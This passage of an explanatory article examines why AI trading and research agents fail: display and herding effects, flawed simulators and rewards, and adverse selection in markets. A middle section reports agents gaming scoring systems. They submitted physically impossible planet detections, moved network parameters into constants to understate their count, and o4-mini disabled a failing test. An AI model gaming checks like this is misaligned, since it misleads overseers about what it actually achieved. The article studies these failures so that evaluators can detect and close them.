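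With 18 pairs of runs for each change, the intervals for total return are too wide to rule out a modest benefit from the news. The effect on decisions can be measured more precisely, and decisions were, if anything, slightly better without the right headlines.

The agents gave news as a reason for 29 percent of their decisions in the normal runs, but an agent's explanation is poor evidence of which signal it followed. After a bad headline about a stock they held, agents sold it 31.4 percent of the time. When Wang hid the headlines, they sold stocks with bad news 31.2 percent of the time, presumably because the price had already fallen.

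All 56 stocks in the benchmark belong to very large companies, and thousands of traders read news about these companies at the same time. Stock prices of small companies react more slowly, so news might be more useful for trading those stocks.

### Chosen because they were on the list

Agents can treat the fact that they were shown something as a signal. In September 2026, Barton and colleagues at DX Research Group published a record of their company's two fleets of trading agents. They had access to every decision but have released only summary figures, so outsiders can't check the raw logs.

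Agents in the second fleet mostly trade with simulated money at live prices. They choose among about 100 perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Each agent sees a list of nine "movers", made up of the three largest gainers, the three largest losers and the three most heavily traded. The agents opened 46.5 percent of their positions in assets on the list, compared with the 8.9 percent expected from random choice.

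This gap doesn't prove that the display influenced the agents, because an agent looking for fast-rising assets might have found the same ones without it. Barton and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Here the cutoff falls between the third-largest gainer, which is the last on the list, and the fourth. The third might attract slightly more buyers anyway because it has usually risen a little more, but that difference should be about as small as the one between fourth and fifth. Only the display changes abruptly between third and fourth, so a jump in purchases there is evidence that the display caused it.

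The agents chose assets just inside the cutoff 1.75 times as often as those just outside it (interval 1.49 to 2.06). They chose the third-largest gainer 290 times and the fourth-largest 160 times. Market conditions were statistically the same on both sides of the cutoff, so they do not explain the difference.

The estimate applies only at the cutoff. It doesn't show how much of the 46.5 percent comes from the display, since the top gainer might attract buyers even if it weren't listed. The true effect at the cutoff may also be larger than 1.75, because the fourth-largest gainer can still appear on the list as one of the most heavily traded assets. The jump also doesn't show that displayed assets are bad trades. Barton and colleagues estimate that this steering cost between nothing and $17,000, while the fleet lost about $217,000 in its first seven weeks.

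### Buying what has just risen

The same agents tended to buy after a rise. Gains of more than 0.75 percent in an hour were 2.46 times as common before their purchases as they were overall. On average, the assets rose 136.5 basis points in the four hours before these purchases and fell 6.9 in the four hours after, a drop not clearly different from zero. Over the first hour, the agents' picks did 7.8 basis points worse than random picks, with an interval from 1.2 to 14.6.

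A recent rise therefore predicted slightly lower returns. A trader who bet against it would still have struggled to profit, because the fleet's standard fee was 5.5 basis points on each side, or 11 for a round trip. The first fleet, which traded a different kind of asset with real money, had a similar result. For each percentage point a token had risen in the four hours before a purchase, the agent's later return was 3.8 basis points lower.

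The agents ignored the size of an asset's recent price swings, which did predict losses. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the size of these swings. The median leverage was five times the agent's own stake in every group. Yet liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because its losses have nearly used up the stake, rose from 0.7 percent in the calmest group to 4.3 percent in the most volatile. The best predictor of leverage was a risk slider that users had set in advance.

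An agent can also follow signals in its memory that no longer apply. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

### Fifteen hundred agents buy one token

The first fleet traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose price depends almost entirely on popularity. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour, and purchases peaked at 441 a minute. The agents had different owners and instructions, but they all ran on the same model and used the same market data.

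Buying on this scale raises the price, which can look like confirmation to the next agent. Many tokens trade through a pool that holds both the token and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and keeps the product of the two balances constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and one million tokens, and 400 agents each spend 0.1 ether. The pool then holds 140 ether and about 714,000 tokens, and the price has almost doubled. At the new price, the agents' 286,000 tokens are worth 56 ether, 16 more than they spent. But if they all sell, they get back only their 40 ether from the pool, and after the fleet's fee of 2.3 percent per trade they have lost about 1.8 ether. The first agents to sell can make money, but only at the expense of the others.

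The real buyers' results are less clear. Of the 908 launch-day buyers, 82 still held the token when Barton and colleagues checked, and 89 percent of those were losing money. The other 826 had already sold, and some may have made a profit.

### When the shared information is right, and when it is wrong

Similar agents can also make a market work better. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for one asset whose true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 and later drops to $90. Some traders buy and sell at random. The others are language-model agents that see recent prices and a roughly correct estimate of the true value. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as these agents replaced more of the random traders.

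Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. When the true value rose and the price lagged behind, many agents concluded that the asset was overpriced and sold it. With only language-model agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were mixed, but with the false comments, only 68 percent of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did, 54 percent from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Real misinformation is rarely this unanimous, and the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily agents obey text in the prompt.

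Agreement among similar agents is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of N agents has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first doesn't. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues reported a variance of 0.021 for one model and 0.010 for an unlimited number, which puts ρ at about 0.48. Two fully independent models would have a variance of 0.0105, almost as low as the unlimited number. The "errors" here are whatever the gap between price and true value doesn't explain, so some may be sensible reactions to other information. Using models from different companies made no clear difference to the correlation. The FEET buyers all shared one model, so an agent that counted their purchases as hundreds of separate opinions would have badly overcounted.

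### Learning from prices that other learners disturb

Agents that learn by trial and error can also mislead one another, because they have to make some random trades to discover what works. Suppose a signal usually leads to a gain of 2 percent. One learner buys on it, but another sells heavily as an experiment and lowers the price by 3 percent. The first learner records a loss of 1 percent and trusts a good signal less. Random disturbances average out over enough trials, but the learner still hasn't seen how the others will trade once they stop experimenting.

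*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) measured this effect in simulated markets based on ten US stocks. One agent trained alongside rational traders who already knew the best strategy, and another trained alongside learners that were all experimenting. Both then traded against the same fully trained opponents. When there were two traders whose combined wealth was 1 percent of the stock's market value, the choice of training partners made almost no difference. When there were five traders with a combined 10 percent, the agent trained with rational partners ended each period with 2.8 percent more wealth than the other agent.

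Even so, other learners' experiments were not the main problem. In that largest case, the learners earned 3.0 points less per period than fully rational traders would have. Gufler and colleagues attribute a loss of 2.9 points to the ordinary difficulty of finding the best response to the other agents and 1.0 to those agents' experiments during training, partly offset by a gain of 0.9 because the learners' opponents left more profit available. The 1.0 is smaller than the 2.8 because its baseline is training with fully trained agents, not with perfectly rational ones.

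The learners also reacted to inputs that should not have mattered. In this market, a single combination of the public data contains everything useful for predicting the next return. Gufler and colleagues varied the data while holding that combination fixed, so an ideal trader would have kept the same position. The learners' share of wealth in the stock, which can range from 0 to 1, varied with a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.41. Choosing the share uniformly at random would give 0.29. A lone learner with little money already had a standard deviation of 0.41, so the problem can arise without other learners. But when the learners' combined wealth was 10 percent of the stock's value, the standard deviation rose from 0.24 with one learner to 0.40 with five.

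Trading firms are unlikely to let several large algorithms experiment at random in a live market, and the language-model agents in rta-bench-1 don't learn from rewards as they trade. But Gufler and colleagues argue that a milder form of the problem is hard to avoid, because firms retrain their models on prices that earlier algorithms helped set. A pattern in those prices may come from a competitor's experiment that has since ended.

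## When the model of the world or the reward is wrong

An agent that learns by trial and error needs more trials than a live market or a physical robot can easily provide, so builders often train it in a simulator. The agent then prefers whatever strategy earned the most reward there, the reward being the number that training teaches it to increase. An error in either the simulator or the reward can make it prefer the wrong strategy.

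### Two rankings that disagree

Suppose a simulator fills every order at the midpoint between bid and ask. One strategy makes 100 trades and gains 0.5 cents on each, while another makes 5 trades and gains 3 cents on each. In the real market, every trade costs one cent more than in the simulator.

| Strategy | Simulator | Real market |
|---|---|---|
| Busy (100 trades) | +50 cents | −50 cents |
| Patient (5 trades) | +15 cents | +10 cents |

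*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a reversal like this a value inversion and uses it to define model exploitation. Two models of the world, T and T′, are exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. Two reward functions, R and R′, are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

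J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π)

A policy (π) gives the probability of each action in each state. A transition model (T) gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function (R) assigns a number to each action in each state. The policy's value, J(π), is its average total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The first definition changes the transition model and keeps the reward function fixed, and the second does the reverse. Both apply to a stated set of policies, Π.

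In the example, T is the simulator, T′ is the real market, π is the busy strategy and π′ is the patient one. Ignoring discounting, π does better than π′ in the simulator (50 > 15) but worse in the real market (−50 < 10), so the two models are exploitable.

The definition depends only on the order of the policies. If each trade cost 0.3 cents, the busy strategy would earn 20 cents and the patient one 13.5, so the simulator would overstate both profits but still rank them correctly. The order changes once the cost passes about 0.37 cents. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee a profit unless the set of policies includes doing nothing. Then any action with a positive apparent edge and a negative real edge produces an inversion, because it beats doing nothing in the simulator and loses to it in the market.

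### What "unavoidable" means

The paper's main theorem is that, in worlds with finitely many states and actions, every pair of models is exploitable if the set of policies contains at least one policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. The theorem excludes models in which every policy has the same value, and pairs of models that rank all policies identically.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities. If some adjustment to those probabilities raises the value in the simulator and lowers it in the real world, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies whose order in the simulator is the reverse of their order in the real world. If no such adjustment exists, the two values always rise and fall together, so the rankings must be identical. Keeping only policies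 within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem.

If two models don't rank all policies identically, their rankings must differ on some pair. Either they rank the pair in opposite orders, or only one of them ranks the two policies as equal. The theorem makes the modest addition that whenever the second kind of difference occurs, the models also rank some pair in the set in opposite orders.

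The theorem also doesn't mean an agent will choose badly. The reversed policies may differ by a thousandth of a cent, or both may be so poor that no agent would pick either. With only a few candidate policies, there may be no reversal, as in the example with a cost of 0.3 cents.

A flawed simulator is more dangerous when an agent searches it thoroughly. Suppose a simulator values trades at midpoint prices and ignores the cost of trading. It offers 1,000 possible trades, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 cents, but each trade really costs 1 cent. An agent that takes only the best 300 makes about 82 cents after costs. A more thorough agent takes all 1,000, because each one adds to its simulated profit. It gains $7.50 in the simulator but loses $2.50 in the market, because most of the extra trades gain less than they cost.

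### Restating a wrong world as a wrong reward

Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. The paper proves this by keeping the world fixed and building a new reward that gives credit for whatever one policy does more often than the other. In the trading example, the agent could trade in the real market but be paid a bonus of 1 cent per trade. The busy strategy would then score 50 and the patient one 15, as in the faulty simulator.

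A wrong reward can cause failures that no wrong model of the world could reproduce. Suppose the designers want an agent to press the left button but reward it for pressing the right one. The reward depends only on which button the agent presses, so a wrong model of what happens afterwards can't change the value of any policy. Improving the simulator won't fix failures like this.

The two problems also differ when the agent has a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for almost any such list, a designer can find a second reward function that ranks the policies somewhat differently without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that was missing from their theorem, but this condition rules out only unusual lists. No such guarantee holds for models of the world, and it is an open question whether simple conditions could provide one.

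### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

Small reversals may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a weaker condition. Two models are ε-exploitable if they prefer opposite policies and each does so by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that affect the agent's choice. δ is the model's largest prediction error, defined as the greatest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any outcome of a single action.

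If ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon only to 101 steps. With the 1 percent error, an agent that plans 100 steps ahead can face reversals of almost 50, when the most any policy could earn is 100. Some world reaches this bound exactly, but in most worlds the reversals will be much smaller.

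The bound is hard to use in a market because δ is the worst error anywhere, not the average. If the simulator always fills some order that the real market always rejects, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to two steps. A short horizon limits only the error in each plan, so an agent that replans every minute can repeat a small mistake all day. The agent will also miss gains that arrive after the horizon.

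### From virtual creatures to real robots

Agents exploited faulty simulators long before language models existed. In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in simulated physics, keeping those that moved best. Some of the swimmers twitched small body parts very fast, and the simulator's rounding errors added up to energy that pushed them through the water. Others exploited a fault in how the simulator handled collisions, launching themselves into the air by knocking two of their own parts together.

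In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tested how such solutions perform outside the simulator. They evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulation, then loaded them onto the real robot. The robot's behavior matched the simulation best when the simulator included a realistic amount of noise. Noise makes it harder for a controller to depend on a coincidence that exists only in the simulator.

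A newer approach looks for the simulator's weak points deliberately. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be 99 percent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial step that an agent learns to repeat. They therefore set up a game. One player searches for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference:

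minimize over simulators M̂: the largest |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)| over all policies π

M is the real environment and V_π is the value of policy π. Unlike training for predictive accuracy, this objective doesn't push a simulator to reproduce details that don't affect value, such as static on a television in the background.

In experiments, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator performed almost as well in the real environment as the best possible policy. The tests used a controlled two-dimensional scenario, so the "real" environment was almost certainly another program. The method also has to collect real data where the simulator may be wrong. That is easy in such a test but can be expensive in a market, where collecting data about fills means placing orders.

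Traders often use the historical record as their simulator. *FORESIGHT-9* (2026) ranked trading agents by their results on real history and then ran them in nine controlled alternative futures. The median rank correlation between the historical and alternative results was −0.80, so agents that did well on history tended to do badly in the alternatives. The agent that ranked first on history came first in only one of the nine futures.

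However, the benchmark's totals imply only four agents per future. With so few, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six, and the nine results aren't independent because they all use the same historical ranking. The alternative futures are also invented, so a reversal shows that the rankings are fragile but not which ranking will hold in the actual future. Two simple rules, holding equal amounts of everything and holding less of whatever is more volatile, each beat 31 of the 36 agent runs.

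The busy strategy also appeared in a live 2025 contest in which six language models traded cryptocurrency. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that the contest's organizer, Nof1, found that agents in early runs "over-traded and took quick, tiny gains that fees erased." Fees explain less of the final standings. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, about a quarter of its $5,671 loss. The winner, Qwen3 Max, paid the most in fees, $1,654, and still made $2,232.

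### Better forecasts and lower returns

An agent with no simulator can still learn the wrong thing from its reward. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to trade Bitcoin. Each day it read prices, trading volume and technical indicators, then classified the next day as bullish, bearish or in between. It learned first from labeled historical data, then through reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward for a correct answer in the correct format.

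Training made the model significantly more accurate than the untrained version, as intended, but its cumulative return in simulated trading was lower. Jang and colleagues attribute this to a reward that ignores risk and the size of price moves.

A reward for accuracy can favor a trading model that loses money over one that makes money. Suppose Bitcoin rises 1 percent on each of nine days and falls 12 percent on the tenth, and two models buy when they predict a rise and short when they predict a fall. The first predicts a rise every day, so it is right 90 percent of the time but loses about 3 percent. The second is right on only six days, including the tenth. It gains 5 percent on the five rises it predicts, loses 4 percent on its mistakes and gains 12 percent on the fall, for a total of about 13 percent. The accuracy reward is still higher for the first model, 9 to 6.

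*The Losing Winner* describes the result as reward hacking, and it fits the formal definition because the more accurate version made less profit. But nothing suggests that the model found a trick. It learned the task its designers chose, which differed from their goal. The experiment covers only one small model and one asset, so the lower return could partly reflect the period tested.

In *JockeyBench* (2026), agents forecast horse races and bet on them. Of 29 configurations, 25 beat a forecast that gave every horse the same chance, but only 13 of 145 betting runs made a profit. The simplest explanation is that the track keeps 20 percent of all bets before sharing out the rest. If a fifth of the money is on one horse, a winning dollar pays back $4, so the horse must win 25 percent of the time for a bettor to break even. To profit, an agent has to beat the crowd by a wide margin, which is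 much harder than beating a forecast of equal chances. Wang and colleagues also found with Raven-Agent that the same forecasts can produce very different returns depending on which bets an agent places and how large they are.

Rewarding an agent directly for profit gives it a very noisy signal. Suppose a strategy really earns 0.1 percent a day and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 2.5 percent. Its average return would take about 2,500 days, or nearly seven years of daily trading, to reach two standard errors above zero, so an agent trained on a few months of profit would mostly learn which of its trades had been lucky. By comparison, if a model picks the right one of three equally likely classes 38 percent of the time, its accuracy would take about a year of daily predictions to reach two standard errors above the 33 percent expected by chance.

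*JockeyBench* therefore measures forecast quality and profit separately. That works for evaluation, but training has to combine the goals somehow. A reasonable compromise is to train the forecaster to be accurate and to output well-calibrated probabilities instead of only class labels, then have separate code choose trades after accounting for costs. This leaves fewer ways for the reward to be wrong, though an agent can still be most accurate in the markets where accuracy is least profitable.

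### Mistaken agents and knowing ones

An agent that gains from a flaw may believe the gain is real, or it may know about the flaw and use it anyway. The score can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence. Sims's creatures fit neither case, since they had no beliefs about the simulator.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) records both kinds of error in unusual detail. The Infinity Machine is a research system in which agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 work on a problem for up to about an hour, write and run their own code, and keep a notebook. Separate software scores the results. Over six days in October 2026, Ganesan applied it to fourteen problems, then ran it three times with no human involvement after launch.

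In one of the unattended runs, an agent mistook an outdated record for the current one. It chose to look for a larger version of a certain error-correcting code and cited a 2026 paper in which the record was 215 words. The agent had checked only papers, and a public leaderboard already listed codes of up to 223 words. Without a check, the search could have "beaten" the 215-word record by rediscovering a public code. A second agent, assigned to audit the task, found the newer record. The first agent then changed the target to 223, and the search matched that record but did not beat it.

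The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring four times. Two cases involved a search for planets in data from the TESS space telescope, where a planet appears as a small dip in a star's brightness. Agents first submitted dips of 500 to 1,200 percent, although a star can't lose more than 100 percent of its light. After Ganesan tightened the rules, an agent wrote in its notebook that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events and duo transits" and submitted 240 supposed planets with one dip each and 39 with two.

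A third case came from a contest to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers. Agents claimed their network had only one adjustable number, or parameter, but they had moved four others into the surrounding code as constants. Under strict counting, the network had five parameters. In the fourth case, a scoring formula gave so much partial credit that an unconfirmed quantum code outscored a confirmed one.

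The agents' own words are the best evidence of what they knew. In the addition contest, they listed the constants under "review risk" when asked what a reviewer might object to, so they understood that the result might not count. The TESS note is weaker evidence because it shows that the agent knew how the scoring worked, but not that it knew Ganesan would object or that the signals weren't planets. Ganesan reports no such statement in the other two cases, and the agents may have been mistaken.

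Of 104 recorded attempts on the fourteen problems, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from. In eight of those, some or all of the gain was false because it came from flaws in the scoring that Ganesan later fixed.

Agents also reported errors that Ganesan had made. Two found that a checking program supplied with their task crashed because parts of it had never been filled in, and another noticed that two files in a benchmark were identical. This is encouraging, but neither error offered an obvious way to score higher, so the agents gave up nothing by reporting them.

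Another unattended run was a better test of temptation because its score was reversed. The task was to find a network that sorts 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that wrote the scoring entered the range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and 179 would have scored 0.364. Agents could have scored higher by submitting worse networks, but none did. They may have chosen not to, or they may not have noticed the error. None of the automatic checks caught it, and if an agent had found a valid network with 179 comparisons, the system would have reported a worse one instead.

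### Why the remedies differ

Telling an agent about the flaw is a useful test of whether it made an honest mistake. A mistaken agent lacks information, so a current record, a live quote or a correct list of costs can fix the problem. The agent that cited 215 changed its target once it had the newer figure, which is consistent with an honest mistake, but it also had to change it to pass the next audit.

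An agent that already knows about a flaw learns nothing from being told about it, and a warning that describes the flaw could lead other agents to it. Designers have to remove the gain from exploiting the flaw. In the addition contest that meant counting the constants, and in the planet search it meant requiring at least three dips and limiting the credit for weak signals. Ganesan concludes that hidden test data and deliberate attempts to fool the scoring worked better than rewriting the instructions. This is one operator's experience without a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the reasoning above.

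CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attributes cheating on evaluations to a gap between what the evaluator wants and what the grader measures. For example, the evaluator may want an agent to fix a software fault, but the grader checks only whether the software passes its tests. In one case, the model o4-mini passed by disabling the failing check. CAISI found that the model had passed 5 of 498 tasks in ways that wouldn't have fixed the real fault. Agents tried unintended solutions much more often than they succeeded with them, so counting only the successes would understate how often agents try to cheat.

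Finding those attempts requires a record of what the agent did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a final score can't distinguish a real solution from one copied from a project's later history. The paper also notes that an agent's intent often appears in its written reasoning before it acts. In two of Ganesan's four cases, the agents had described the exploit in writing before Ganesan found it in the scores.

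An agent's written reasoning can confirm that it knew about a flaw, but an agent that doesn't mention the flaw may still have known about it. The agents in the addition contest mentioned the constants only when asked about risks, and an agent that wanted to hide an exploit could leave it out of its notes. When the record doesn't show whether the agent knew, it is safer to both correct the agent's information and close the loophole, since an honestly mistaken agent loses nothing when a false gain is no longer rewarded.

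## Opportunities offered by someone who knows more

An offer from a real person avoids most of the artifacts described so far, because the price is current and somebody will honour it. But the person may have made the offer for a reason that makes it a bad one to accept. Better-informed parties tend to offer mainly the deals that are bad for the other side, a problem economists call adverse selection.

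### Why a willing seller is bad news

The argument has three premises:

1. The other party can choose whether to trade.
2. It may know something about the value of the deal that the agent doesn't.
3. It trades when it expects to gain.

If all three conditions hold, the other party agrees more often when the deal is worse for the agent than it looks, even if nobody lies. The agent should therefore lower its estimate of a deal's value once the other party accepts it.

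A seller's willingness to sell can be bad enough news to stop a deal that would benefit both sides. Akerlof (1970) showed this with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. In a dollar version of his example, cars are worth anywhere from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and 50 percent more to buyers. Only the owner knows how good a car is. A buyer who offers $1,000 might expect to gain $500, because the average car is worth $1,500 to a buyer. But owners whose cars are worth more than $1,000 to them won't sell. The cars on sale are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to the buyer, so the buyer loses $250 on average.

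A lower offer doesn't help, because more owners of good cars then withdraw. At any price p, the buyer gets a car worth 0.75p on average, and so loses money on average. To profit, buyers would have to value each car at more than twice what its owner does.

### The no-trade theorem

Akerlof's buyers at least want cars. In many financial trades, each side wants only to profit from having the better estimate. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that private information alone gives nobody a reason to trade if four assumptions hold:

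- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Before the information arrives, the traders have already made every trade that would benefit them all.
- They agree on how to interpret information, even if they started with different beliefs.
- When a trade happens, everyone knows that it is possible and that everyone accepts it, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

Under these assumptions, traders are at best indifferent to any proposed trade, and those who dislike risk refuse it. This is because if everyone could agree to a trade after seeing their information, they could have agreed beforehand to make it whenever that situation arose. That agreement would have benefited them, which contradicts the second assumption.

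Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a one-dollar bet. One trader bets on Yes and the other on No, and there are five possible situations.

| Situation | How often it occurs | Chance of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

The Yes trader can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and the No trader can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. If situation 3 occurs, the Yes trader knows it is 3 or 4 and calculates a 67 percent chance of Yes, while the No trader knows it is 2 or 3 and calculates a 67 percent chance of No. Each thinks they have an edge of 33 cents, but the chance is 50 percent, so the bet is worth nothing to either.

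Each trader can work this out by asking when the other would refuse. The No trader recognizes situation 1 and refuses there. A Yes trader who knows it is 1 or 2 therefore infers that an accepted bet means situation 2, where Yes is unlikely, and refuses too. A No trader who knows it is 2 or 3 then concludes that an accepted bet means 3. The same reasoning, starting from situation 5, leads the Yes trader to 3 as well. Both now know that the bet is even, so any fee would make them decline it.

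Thinking about the other side just once isn't enough. A naive No trader would accept in both 3 and 4, so a Yes trader who asks only whether such a trader would accept learns nothing and bets.

### A fair-looking quote that loses money

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) studies markets where only some traders have private information. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents, and news due in an hour will move it to 60 or 40 with equal probability. Thirty percent of the traders who arrive already know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. An agent posts a bid of 48 cents and an ask of 52.

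It gains 2 cents from each uninformed trader. The informed ones buy at 52 only when the value is about to be 60, and sell at 48 only when it is about to be 40, so the agent loses 8 cents to each of them. Its average result per trade is

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −1 cent

The agent correctly values the contract at 50 cents, and its quotes are evenly spaced around that value. It still loses money because people are more likely to sell to it when the value is about to fall. The contracts it buys at 48 cents are worth 47 on average, so it loses 1 cent per contract where it appeared to gain 2.

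To break even, the agent has to set its bid below 50 and its ask above 50 by the share of informed traders times the size of the move. Here that is 0.3 × 10 = 3 cents, so the agent bids 47 and asks 53. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the dealer's ask is the asset's average value given that the next customer wants to buy.

If the spread gets too wide, the uninformed traders leave. Suppose none of them will pay more than 4 cents to trade. Once more than 40 percent of traders are informed, no quote breaks even and the market shuts down. It stays shut until the informed traders leave or their information gets out some other way. An agent that finds an empty order book and posts the only quote may therefore be trading mostly with people who know more than it does.

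This kind of spread is also hard to see in past prices. If the spread comes entirely from adverse selection, a purchase at 53 cents raises the estimated value to 53, and the next trade's price averages 53 too. Roll's formula then has no price reversals to measure, so it gives a spread of zero when the real one is 6 cents.

The share of informed traders varies widely between markets and is likely to be high when a contract depends on a decision that a few people make in private, as some political contracts do. Political markets make up 4 percent of Polymarket's markets but 36 percent of its trading volume, according to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026).

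### The winner's curse

In an auction, the bidders' errors help decide who wins. Suppose an oil tract is worth $10 million to whichever company gets it. Each company's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $3 million, and each company bids 20 percent less than its estimate. The winner's results are as follows.

| Bidders | Winner's average estimate | Winner's average bid | Average profit |
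|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $11.7 million | $9.4 million | +$0.6 million |
| 5 | $13.5 million | $10.8 million | −$0.8 million |
| 10 | $14.6 million | $11.7 million | −$1.7 million |

As with the optimizer's curse, the highest estimate is usually too high. But a company that makes one unbiased estimate of a single tract avoids the optimizer's curse and still suffers the winner's curse, because it is bidding against companies whose estimates it can't see. Each bidder should ask what the tract is worth if everyone else's estimate is lower than its own. That value falls as the number of rivals grows, although bidders naturally react to more competition by bidding higher.

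Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the winner's curse in 1971. The best-known example is the 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, so the winners paid $530 million more than they needed to. The gap shows how widely the bids differed, and wide disagreement about value makes the curse severe. It doesn't show that the winners lost money, because a company with better geological data than its rivals might also be right to outbid them by a large margin.

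### Zillow's houses

The property website Zillow started buying houses for quick resale in 2018 through Zillow Offers, a service that used automated valuations to make fast cash offers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the service. Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter because it had bought houses for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it hadn't bought yet. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down averages about $31,000 per house bought in that quarter, or 8 percent of the average sale price.

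Zillow blamed the failure of its home-buying business on the difficulty of predicting house prices six months ahead, as ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

Adverse selection is another possible cause, since an owner may know about a damp basement that a valuation program misses. Suppose a company makes offers on 100 houses, half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. If 60 percent of owners accept the high offers and 20 percent accept the low ones, the company buys 40 houses and overpays by $10,000 on average, yet its valuations would look unbiased in a test of all 100 houses.

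Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found that instant buyers concentrate on markets where houses sell easily and automated valuations are accurate, as a company would if it feared adverse selection. They argue that this risk comes from the need for speed, because a fast offer misses features that an algorithm can't easily capture. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, add that these companies rely on sellers' own descriptions of their houses.

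The timing suggests that forecast error was the main cause of Zillow's sudden loss. Owners had known more than Zillow about their houses since the service began, so adverse selection alone should have produced a steadier loss. But each problem makes the other worse. When a forecast lags behind a cooling market, offers are too high everywhere, and owners who have noticed the change are more likely to accept. Purchases then rise just as they become less profitable. Zillow's 9,680 purchases are consistent with this account, but the company may also have been expanding on purpose. Zillow also said that limited capacity for renovation and resale had held back its sales.

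Buchak and colleagues' data end in 2018, according to Stanford's business school, so they can't show what happened in 2021. A better test would use houses whose owners rejected Zillow's offers. If those houses also sold for less than Zillow had offered, its forecasts were too high in general. If only the houses Zillow bought sold for less than it had offered, the cause was adverse selection.

### People who trade for other reasons

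Some offers are still worth accepting, because many people trade for reasons unrelated to private information. Someone who has lost a job may sell shares to pay the rent, and a farmer may sell wheat before the harvest to be sure of the price. These cases violate the theorem's second assumption, because some trades that benefit both sides are still available. Glosten and Milgrom's model depends on such traders. If only 10 percent of traders in the earlier example had been informed, the agent would have earned 1 cent per trade with the same quotes of 48 and 52.

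Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz raised a different objection in 1980, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices already reflected everything anyone could discover, nobody could earn back the cost of research. People would stop doing it, and prices would no longer reflect the information. So prices have to stay wrong by enough for people to earn back what they spend on research.

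Real edges must therefore exist, but their size should be roughly proportional to the cost of finding them. An agent that has spent weeks assembling data nobody else has is more likely to have an edge than one that has read a public headline. As research gets cheaper, the edge needed to cover its cost should shrink.

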